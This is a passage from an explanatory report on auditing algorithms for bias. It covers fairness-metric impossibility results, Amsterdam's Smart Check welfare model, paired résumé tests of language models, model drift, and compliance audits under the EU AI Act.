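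Chouldechova thinks unequal positive predictive values (PPVs) may be the best option in some cases. A designer can produce these by setting a different cut-off for each group, a method that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes. But this treats two people with the same score differently because of their group, which could expose a US employer to a claim of intentional discrimination.

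Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores. They start from three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 have the property.
- People who have the property receive the same average score, x, in both groups.
- People who lack the property receive the same average score, y, in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the system predicts perfectly. To see why, note that the average of a calibrated score across a whole group equals the group's base rate, so that each group must satisfy

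p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

Two groups with different values of p can both satisfy this equation only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the metrics can agree but don't always. Giving everyone the same score would always make them agree in that case, but the scores would be useless.

Researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that their definitions of fairness could not all be met at once, according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026). Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ between groups, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, in the strict forms that apply to whole scores. They also prove that passing a finite list of fairness criteria never certifies that a system is fair, because if the groups'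 data differ at all, the system will violate some criterion that is not on the list. A longer list can still reduce how much unfairness goes unnoticed.

### How much approximate fairness helps

Few people insist on exactly equal rates, and allowing small differences between groups makes it easier to satisfy several metrics at once. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that fit Chouldechova's formula. When they allowed each metric to differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points, they found many combinations that satisfied all three, as long as the base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

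More accurate software can stay within the tolerance much more easily. Suppose that it caught 40 of group A's 50 faulty claims with 4 false alarms, and 24 of group B's 30 with 3 false alarms. The false negative rate would be 20% in both groups, the PPVs 91% and 89%, and the false positive rates 8% and 4%. All the gaps would be within 5 points, but claimants with correct claims would still be almost twice as likely to be investigated in group A as in group B. Less accurate software with PPVs between 70% and 75% could stay within the tolerance only by missing at least 60% of group A's faulty claims.

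Bell and colleagues also looked for selections that satisfied all three metrics in five real datasets, and often found them. But they already knew the outcomes when they chose the people, so they showed that such selections exist, not that a model could make them in advance. In Ukrainian exam data, they found none for the German exam, where the outcome rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

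Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold if people adjust their behaviour in response to the decision rule, for example by choosing whether to comply with it.

### Errors in the label

Every metric in the table except demographic parity depends on a label, the recorded outcome that the auditor treats as the truth. Wrong labels make the metric wrong. COMPAS is meant to predict new offences, but the records show only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives may have reoffended without being arrested.

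Inaccurate labels can create the difference in base rates. If group B had 50 faulty claims but investigators found only 30, the two groups would have the same true base rate, and the apparent conflict between metrics would result from uneven investigation.

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. US health systems use commercial algorithms to identify patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on their treatment. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

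*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed an audit that used cost as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. An auditor therefore needs to examine the label before calculating anything. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs or outcomes.

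### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

These problems combined in Amsterdam, which had tried harder than most cities to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed worth investigating. In June 2025, the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city had disclosed the code and run the journalists' tests on its own data because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records.

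The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Its labels therefore reflected the judgement of the city's own staff, which the city admitted was partly subjective. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended on the metric:

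| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three metrics show non-Dutch applicants faring worse, while the false discovery rate shows the reverse. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

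The city measured the false positive share, which is the proportion of all applicants in a group who were wrongly flagged. This made the disparity look smaller than the false positive rate did, because that rate is calculated only among applicants whom the labels did not mark as worth investigating. Non-Dutch applicants had a false positive share 29% higher than Dutch applicants, but a false positive rate 70% higher. The figures imply that the labels marked about 60% of non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, and 47% of Dutch applicants, so the model could wrongly flag a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group. If past investigators had been too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the city's metric would have concealed some of the harm.

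The city then tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that were worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and did the opposite among the other cases. Before the change, applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be flagged by mistake. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

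From June to August 2023, the reweighted model screened all new applications in a live pilot. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more women than men. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations and make them more productive, but the number rose, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers had chosen the cases. In November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project, and the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry now lists Smart Check as out of use.

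Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and it had not shown up in any test on old cases.

### How auditors choose

A sensible way to start choosing a metric is to consider who bears each kind of error. In a fraud check or a bail decision, a false positive harms someone who did nothing wrong, so the false positive rate matters. Chouldechova calculates this harm under a simple rule that gives everyone rated high risk the longer of two sentences. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences equals the gap between their false positive rates multiplied by the difference in length between the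 two sentences.

When a system selects people for help, the worse error is usually missing someone who needs it. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical prediction models, prioritizes equal false negative rates for a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, it prioritizes calibration.

The two kinds of error sometimes harm different people. Chouldechova cites estimates that, in criminal justice, a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false positive. Anyone who accepts those estimates would tolerate many more false positives to avoid false negatives, but the defendants harmed by the false positives would not be the people who benefited.

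The law may specify the metric, as New York's does by requiring impact ratios. Otherwise, auditors have little guidance. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) reports that legal requirements and organisational habit often drive the choice, and that practitioners commonly apply one metric to every characteristic they examine. People without technical training may choose differently. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants picked metrics for judging a system's outcomes, and only six used the same metric or combination throughout.

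Some metrics cannot be calculated from the available data. Employers never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so an auditor of hiring software can calculate selection rates, and perhaps the share of recruits who perform well, but not false positive or false negative rates. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject. The missing data are a good practical reason to use impact ratios in hiring, despite the objections to demographic parity.

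Error rates also need larger samples, because the auditor divides each group again by outcome. In a group of 40 claimants with a base rate of 10%, only four claims are faulty, so missing one more raises the false negative rate by 25 percentage points. Significance tests and minimum group sizes therefore matter more for error rates than for impact ratios.

### Should there be a default metric?

One view is that choosing a metric is a political decision that auditors shouldn't make. Each metric distributes errors differently, and statistics can measure the resulting harm but can't determine who should bear it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that group metrics contain hidden moral assumptions, which an audit can reveal. The people affected may also object to something that no metric measures. In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that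 includes benefit recipients, called on the city to abandon Smart Check. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The case for a default metric is mainly practical. A vendor that can choose its metric after seeing the results will often find one that its system passes, and buyers cannot compare vendors that use different metrics. If organisations in practice choose metrics out of habit, leaving the choice open does not let the public decide either.

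Calibration is the strongest candidate among fairness metrics for risk scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan consider it "clearly crucial" for a risk tool, and specialists in educational and psychological testing have long accepted it as a standard. But if calibration had been the only test, COMPAS would have passed, and the health algorithm might well have passed too if its scores had been checked against health care costs.

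A better default might be to publish the base rate, false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV for every group, wherever the outcomes are known. All four come from the same confusion matrix, so reporting them takes little extra work, and readers could check the metric they care about. The deployer would still have to decide in advance which gap would make it stop using the system, and explain why. Amsterdam chose its metric before the pilot began, which made it harder to claim afterwards that the model had passed.

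## How do AI developers test their own models for bias?

Amsterdam knew which decision its welfare model would inform and could test it on thousands of old cases. Companies that build general language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have neither advantage. They test a model before release, and customers then use it to rank job applicants, summarise loan files or do things the developer never considered. Standard internal auditing methods assume a product with one purpose, and developers of general models have kept only some of these methods.

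### An internal audit from start to finish

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out five stages for auditing a system before launch, borrowing from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The paper illustrates the stages with two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

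1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for, which principles the company has promised to follow and whom the product could harm. They barely touch the system at this point.
2. Mapping: they record who built each part, interview those people and start a list of possible failures. A false alarm from the child abuse tool could break up a family, and a miss could leave a child injured or dead.
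3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the engineers should have written. These include a datasheet about the training data and a model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. The photo booth's datasheet shows that 78% of the people in its training photos were 45 or younger.
4. Testing: they feed the system inputs chosen to trigger the failures on the list, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
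5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo booth might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, while the company might cancel the child abuse tool.

Raji and colleagues did not specify how similar results must be across groups for a product to be acceptable. They also acknowledged that internal auditors share the company's interests, and warned that an audit could turn into reputation management.

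Developers still publish descendants of the model card, now usually called system cards, and still red-team their models, which means attacking them before release. They also report some fixes. Anthropic's *claude fable 5*, a system card from June 2026, says that the company's new models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its earlier models did, and that new instructions in its own chat app mostly fixed the problem. An employer that connects its own software to the model would not get those instructions.

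The stages that depend on knowing how a model will be used are harder to carry out. A developer can forbid some uses in its terms, but it cannot interview everyone who will build on the model or list everyone their products will affect.

### Why language models are harder to audit

A bias auditor normally starts with a pool of applicants, but a general-purpose model has no such pool from which to calculate selection rates or an impact ratio. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore argues against setting a threshold such as the four-fifths rule for these models. It recommends that developers disclose what they know about the system and test it with varied designs and inputs, so that someone who knows the eventual use can judge the results.

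Models often answer in prose, which is harder to compare than a score. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had language models write short recommendations for male and female versions of the same résumés, and counted the adjectives. The women's recommendations contained more words about warmth and fewer about assertiveness, largely because the models echoed descriptions that the researchers had put in the résumés. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) automates the search for biased prose. A program asks the model questions that mention a trait such as a person's sex, a second language model scores the answers for bias, and the program rewrites the questions to look for more. This can find topics that a human tester would have missed, although the second model may have biases of its own.

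Results can also depend on the prompt, and no developer can test every prompt that its customers will write. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

### A paired test, step by step

Developers who have no real applicants can run a paired test with invented ones. As in field experiments with fictional CVs, the tester changes only a sign of group membership, such as the name on a résumé or loan file, and compares the model's outputs.

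The tester first prepares the file. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with real applications for teaching jobs. They removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and mentions of a husband or wife, since any of these might contradict the gender or race they were about to assign. They then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups.

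A name also hints at education, income and citizenship, so testers use many names for each group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups. It gives men and women of the same race the same surname, so the surname cannot explain a gender gap. Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models to guess the race and gender of the invented applicants, and in most cases the guesses matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

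Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Testers can ask repeatedly and average the answers, or they can set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. Suppose a tester submits five résumés, ten times each under a man's name and ten times each under a woman's, and averages the scores out of 100:

| Résumé | Man's name | Woman's name | Difference |
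|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 73 | +2 |
| B | 64 | 65 | +1 |
| C | 82 | 81 | −1 |
| D | 58 | 61 | +3 |
| E | 76 | 76 | 0 |

The average difference is 1.0 point in the woman's favour. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.58, so the standard error of the average is 1.58 ÷ √5, or 0.71. With only five résumés, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 3.0, so the model may not favour women at all. If 100 résumés gave the same average and spread, the interval would run from 0.7 to 1.3. Asking a thousand times about the same five résumés would help much less, because the model might treat a sixth one differently. For the same reason, a test with one man's name and one woman's name reveals little about other names.

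If the model answers only yes or no, the useful pairs are those where the two versions get different answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applicants for each model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, treated both applicants alike in all but 1,396 pairs. In 953 of those it accepted only the applicant with a distinctively white name, and in 443 only the one with a distinctively Black name. The gap is therefore 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, and the odds within the split pairs were 2.15 to 1 in favour of the white name. McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such a split:

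χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For comparison, Keita and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment in which real US employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often.

### Which groups do the models favour?

Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral on 801 applications to a Texas school district, asking for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the only model they used for further checks, the pattern held when they reworded the prompts and when they told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. It also held when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly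 white one in West Virginia.

Newer studies disagree about gender, partly because their tasks differ. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) covers job applicants in Japan. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models act as venture capital investors and consider the same startup pitch from different founders. Keita and colleagues asked models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions.

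| Study | Models and task | Gender | Race or origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models (13 for gender), yes or no to an interview | The 2023 model favoured men by 1.9 points; 10 of 12 later models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points | The 2023 model favoured white names by 2.1 points; 9 of 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | 5 models, score for an applicant | Women scored higher by 0.22 standard deviations on average; Llama 3.3 showed no significant gap | Not reported |
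| Facchini | 10 models, amount to invest | Women received more in all 16 runs, by 0.07 to 0.54 standard deviations | Varied by model and date |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 models, salary estimate | Men's estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher in every model | Varied by model |

The two figures in standard deviations are not directly comparable because the Japanese study divides by the spread of the differences within pairs, as in the worked example, while Facchini divides by the spread of all the investments.

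Wording explains part of the disagreement. In Keita and colleagues' main test, the male and female résumés differed in their descriptions as well as their names, so a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". In a second experiment with 300 résumés and four models, they varied the two separately. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in every model, by 1.0% to 2.9%. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter. When the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training, only one model showed a significant effect.

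Some models still give men higher salaries based on a name, while most models in the other studies favour women. The difference may come from the tasks. A model could reproduce the labour market's pay gap when it estimates what someone would earn, yet favour women when it chooses whom to interview. If so, an employer needs to test the model on each task it uses it for.

Another explanation, from Gao and colleagues, is that developers' later training reversed an earlier bias. But they tested only one model from 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues found that an early 2024 version of the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured women and minorities. The two studies used different versions and different tasks, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Facchini's results are better evidence about recent models, since they include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, which both favoured female founders.

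A small average difference between groups can hide a large gap for a particular job. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a model called Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. At those scores, an employer with a cut-off of 80 would have screened out the résumé only under the Hispanic men's names. With so many groups and jobs compared, however, the gap could be due to chance and would need a repeat test.

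A paired test measures only how a model responds to the details the tester changes. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and the models could still infer many applicants' race and gender from the rest of the application.

### What developers publish

Most of the bias tests that developers publish are further from real decisions. A recent Anthropic system card has three tests under "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Anthropic says the June 2026 models' results in this area were similar to those of its previous models. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for political bias on 500 prompts and reported a reduction of about 30%, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. Political slant matters to people who ask a chatbot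 about politics, but an employer could not learn from this result whether the model marks down older applicants.

Each question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, follows a short story about two people from different groups. For example, the story might describe a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old waiting at a help desk, and the question might be which of them was bad with computers. In one version, the story doesn't contain enough information to tell, and the right answer is to say so. In the other, the story includes the answer, which may contradict the stereotype. Testers count the model's right answers and check whether its wrong ones follow the stereotype.

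A model could answer every BBQ question correctly and still score one group's résumés slightly lower. Hiring software requires a score and gives the model no option to answer that nobody can tell, and the bias appears only when someone compares many scores. Keita and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that support this concern. Sorokovikova and colleagues compared three tasks and found negligible bias in benchmark answers but pronounced bias in salary negotiation advice. Bai and colleagues found that models that passed explicit bias tests still relied on stereotypes when comparing two candidates.

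Researchers at AI developers have also published more realistic tests. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had a model make hypothetical decisions about people, and Gaebler and colleagues say the disparities in that test resembled those in their own study. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI compared a chatbot's replies to users with different names. These are useful checks on a model, but a deployed decision also depends on the employer's prompt and cut-off, and on the recruiter who reads the output. In Gaebler and colleagues' test of the original applications, more Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones received the top rating of 5, but white applicants more often received at least a 4. The sample was too small for precise estimates. Even so, an employer could change who benefits by moving the cut-off, without changing the model.

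*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI examine the model, while only 3% examine the full system.

### How an audit expires

An audit of a language model can go out of date even if the deployer changes nothing. Many organisations use a model that runs on its provider's computers and request it by a name such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The provider can change how it runs the model, for example by adding a safety filter. Facchini calls this version drift. The provider can also retire the model or answer requests for it with a different one, which Facchini calls product drift.

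Facchini looked for both by repeating the investment test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total. The main bias favoured founders from elite universities such as Harvard. Education is not a protected characteristic, but the effect was large and appeared in every model, which made changes easier to detect.

Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Its preference for elite founders had shrunk from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.37, and a preference of 0.30 for French names over white American ones had disappeared. The prompts were identical, and a further run five weeks later gave results similar to the second round's, so randomness is a less likely explanation. A joint test of nine effects showed a significant change (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly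 once Facchini treated the 36 founder names as the sample and corrected for multiple tests. The evidence for a change in the model's overall behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence for a change in any particular bias.

Replacing a model can reduce bias on one measure while increasing it on another. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its 2026 successor did so 33 points more often. Among founders who received funding, however, the gap in amounts fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have recorded an improvement.

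Providers decide when such changes happen. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before they retire a generally available model, but in the two cases Facchini could check, they gave three months. Anthropic promises 60 days, and Google sets no minimum for stable models. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. In October 2026 Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in a changelog, which a customer could easily miss. New York accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, longer than any of these notice periods.

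### What to record

Facchini recommends using a fixed version of a model where the provider offers one, and keeping enough information to separate a change in the model from a change in the test:

- for every response, the model name requested, the name of the model that answered and any fingerprint, a code that identifies the provider's server set-up
- the exact prompt and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text
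- the scale, currency and rounding rules for the answers

Facchini did not record the name of the model that answered in the first round, and so cannot determine what changed in the system served under the name GPT-4.1. A deployer that keeps full records can repeat the audit whenever the provider announces a retirement or redirect, or when the fingerprint changes.

Records will not show every change. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although the model name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini repeated the run only once and cannot rule out normal variation. A deployer could inexpensively rerun a small, fixed set of paired files every month, which might reveal a change the provider had not announced.

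Facchini also proposes auditing a provider's successive models as a group, because the preference for elite founders persisted across all of them. Such an audit could show that a bias is likely to recur in the next model, but auditors would still need to measure its size. Some biases, like GPT-4.1's preference for French names, may not last. An organisation can avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on its own servers, because the model then changes only when the organisation changes it.

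## What does a compliance audit examine?

The records that Facchini recommends are useful only if staff keep them and someone repeats the tests when a provider changes its model. Unlike a bias audit, a compliance audit could show whether both happen.

### From a requirement to an opinion

Compliance auditors borrow their method from financial auditing. When a company reports that customers owe it €2 million, the auditor works out what must be true for that figure to be right, gathers evidence such as contracts and letters from a sample of customers, and gives a formal opinion on the accounts. Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, adapt this method to algorithms and call the result a criterion audit. They all work for BABL AI, which has used the framework for paid audits since 2022, so they write from experience but also benefit if more organisations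 buy such audits.

A criterion audit turns a requirement into an opinion in five steps:

1. The auditor starts with the wording of the requirement, for example that a vendor must manage the risk of its hiring software discriminating.
2. The auditor breaks this into criteria. Lam and colleagues use three here: a person or committee is accountable for the risk, the duties are clearly defined, and the person or committee has carried them out.
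3. The vendor supplies evidence for each criterion, such as a committee's charter and minutes. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, perhaps by reading message logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor makes a finding on each criterion. If the committee has no influence over changes to the product, the second criterion is not met, however often the committee meets.
5. The findings support an opinion on the whole system. Every criterion must be met, so one failure is enough for a negative opinion.

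Auditors can run the tests themselves, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or review tests the company has run, which they call indirect verification. Indirect verification is cheaper for a company with many systems and a competent internal audit team, but direct assessment better protects against approval without proper scrutiny.

Financial auditors can issue four kinds of opinion, including a disclaimer, which they use when they could not reach a conclusion and must explain why. Lam and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for AI audits. Without one, a reader cannot easily tell a system that failed from one whose owner withheld the evidence.

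### Whether a control exists, is well designed and works

Auditors use the word "control" for any measure meant to prevent or catch a fault. For example, an employer might have a recruiter review every applicant the software rejects. To test whether this control exists, the auditor checks that the employer has a written rule and assigned someone to do the reviews. To test its design, the auditor considers whether the review could catch a wrongful rejection if everyone followed the rule. A recruiter who sees only a score and has 20 seconds for each applicant probably couldn't catch one. To test whether the control works, the auditor looks at what recruiters actually did.

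That last test usually relies on a sample. Suppose recruiters skipped the review for 5% of rejected applicants. An auditor who checks 25 of those applicants' files at random has a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of finding no skipped reviews. To get that chance below 5%, the auditor needs to check 59 files. Even if no reviews were skipped, they may be worthless if the recruiters approved every rejection without reading the file. An auditor could check for this by adding a few obviously wrong rejections to the review queue.

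Lam and colleagues' three governance criteria follow roughly the same order, but the last one requires only that the committee has carried out its duties, which it could do without reducing any bias.

How much an auditor needs to test depends on how well the controls work. The rules for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, distinguish three risks: that a fault arises in the first place (inherent risk), that the company's controls miss it (control risk) and that the auditor misses it too (detection risk). Financial auditors often multiply the three:

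audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If the auditor estimates inherent risk at 50%, control risk at 40% and detection risk at 25%, audit risk (the chance of wrongly approving a faulty system) is their product, 5%. If the controls turn out not to work, control risk rises to 100% and audit risk to 12.5%. To bring audit risk back to 5%, the auditor would have to test thoroughly enough to cut detection risk to 10%. The percentages are estimates, so the formula is more useful for planning an audit than for reporting its reliability.

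### Bias in training data under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 10 covers the data that providers (the Act's word for vendors) use to train and test these systems. The text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires an "examination in view of possible biases" that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

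Article 10 does not list the groups to compare, choose a metric or set a limit on how much they may differ. An auditor has to write criteria that fill these gaps. For a vendor that trains hiring software on past job applications, they might look like this:

| Criterion | Documents and logs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor has a written procedure for examining training data for bias | The procedure, its approval date and the name of the person responsible | Check that the vendor approved it before training began |
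| The procedure could find the biases that matter in hiring | The groups, metrics and minimum group sizes, with reasons; a definition of the label | Run it on data in which the auditor has planted a bias |
| Staff applied it to the data behind the version on sale | Results, code, training log and a fingerprint of each dataset | Rerun the examination and compare the results |
| The vendor dealt with each bias it found, or justified leaving it | List of issues, decisions and repeat tests | Follow a sample of issues from discovery to repair |

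Suppose the vendor has a sound procedure and a good report on 60,000 past applications, half of them from women. Employers had invited 12% of the men and 11% of the women to interview. But the training log shows that the vendor later added 20,000 applications from a new customer, and nobody examined them. The auditor asks staff to run the procedure on this batch, also half from women, and finds that the new customer had invited 12% of the men but only 6% of the women.

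The auditor would find the first two criteria met and the third not met. The vendor should have examined the gap, although it doesn't prove that the new customer discriminated or that the software learned to favour men. A single check of the combined data could have missed the gap, because the rates across all 80,000 applications are 12% and 9.75%, an impact ratio of 0.81, while the ratio in the new customer's records is 0.5.

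If staff had examined the new batch but kept no results, the auditor would report that the evidence was insufficient. If they had kept the results and only misdated the report, the auditor could call the criterion met and recommend better record-keeping. Either finding would cover only the examination of the data, not the rest of Article 10. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quotes a separate requirement that data be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. An auditor would need further criteria to catch, for example, a dataset with no applicants over 55.

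EU privacy law treats applicants' race as sensitive data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider must record why it needed the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, and keep other parties from accessing them. The last condition, read literally, could keep an external auditor from seeing the data. The auditor might then have to watch the provider's staff rerun the test before the provider deletes the data.

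### What an auditor examines besides fairness

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover the first seven rows of the table below. The last two rows concern the people a system affects, and an auditor could use several requirements from Colorado's new law for those rows.

| Area | What the auditor asks | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Has the organisation worked out who could be harmed, and does it update the list? | Dated risk register, decisions about each risk |
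| Data governance | Where did the data come from, and what do they really measure? | Contracts, data descriptions, label definitions |
| Documentation | Does the description match the version in use? | Technical file, release history |
| Logging | Can staff reconstruct a decision made six months ago? | Logs for a few decisions the auditor chooses |
| Human oversight | Can reviewers understand and reverse an output, and do they? | Training records, rates of reversal, interviews |
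| Accuracy | Does the system perform on real cases as the vendor promised? | Test reports, results since launch |
| Security | Could an applicant manipulate the score with hidden text in a CV? | Attack tests, incident reports |
| Notices | Did people learn in time that software was involved? | Copies of notices with delivery dates |
| Complaints | Did someone investigate, and could the decision change? | Complaint files, response times, outcomes |

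Some of these areas also matter to a bias audit. Without logs, a bias auditor may have no decisions to count. An auditor of the health algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness would also have needed to ask what the data really measured.

### Who checks, and what comes of it

The main regimes differ greatly in who checks a system. Several don't require anyone outside the company to examine it before it is used on people.

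| Regime | Who checks | Result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: most stand-alone high-risk systems | The provider | The provider's own declaration that the system conforms | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: biometric systems | The provider or an outside "notified body" | A declaration, with a certificate if a notified body is involved | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the law for that product | Depends on the law for that product | From 2 August 2028 |
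| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | A certificate for the organisation's management system | Voluntary; published in 2023 |
| Digital Services Act | An independent auditor | An opinion: positive, positive with comments, or negative | Already applies to the largest platforms |
| Colorado | The attorney general, if there is reason to investigate | Possible penalties | From 1 January 2027 |
| California | Mostly the business itself, subject to enforcement by the state | Notices, risk assessments and records | In stages since October 2025 |

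#### The EU AI Act

The Act calls its check a conformity assessment. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, the Act, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), requires the provider to use a procedure based on internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". Under *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the way it designed and monitors the system matches that documentation.

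None of the steps requires the assessors to be separate from the team that built the system. If they are the same people, the assessment falls outside Birhane and colleagues' definition of an audit. Lam and colleagues cite Mökander and colleagues' argument that conformity assessments should still count as audits, although the Act doesn't use the word. The assessment does at least require the provider to produce documents that an authority can later inspect.

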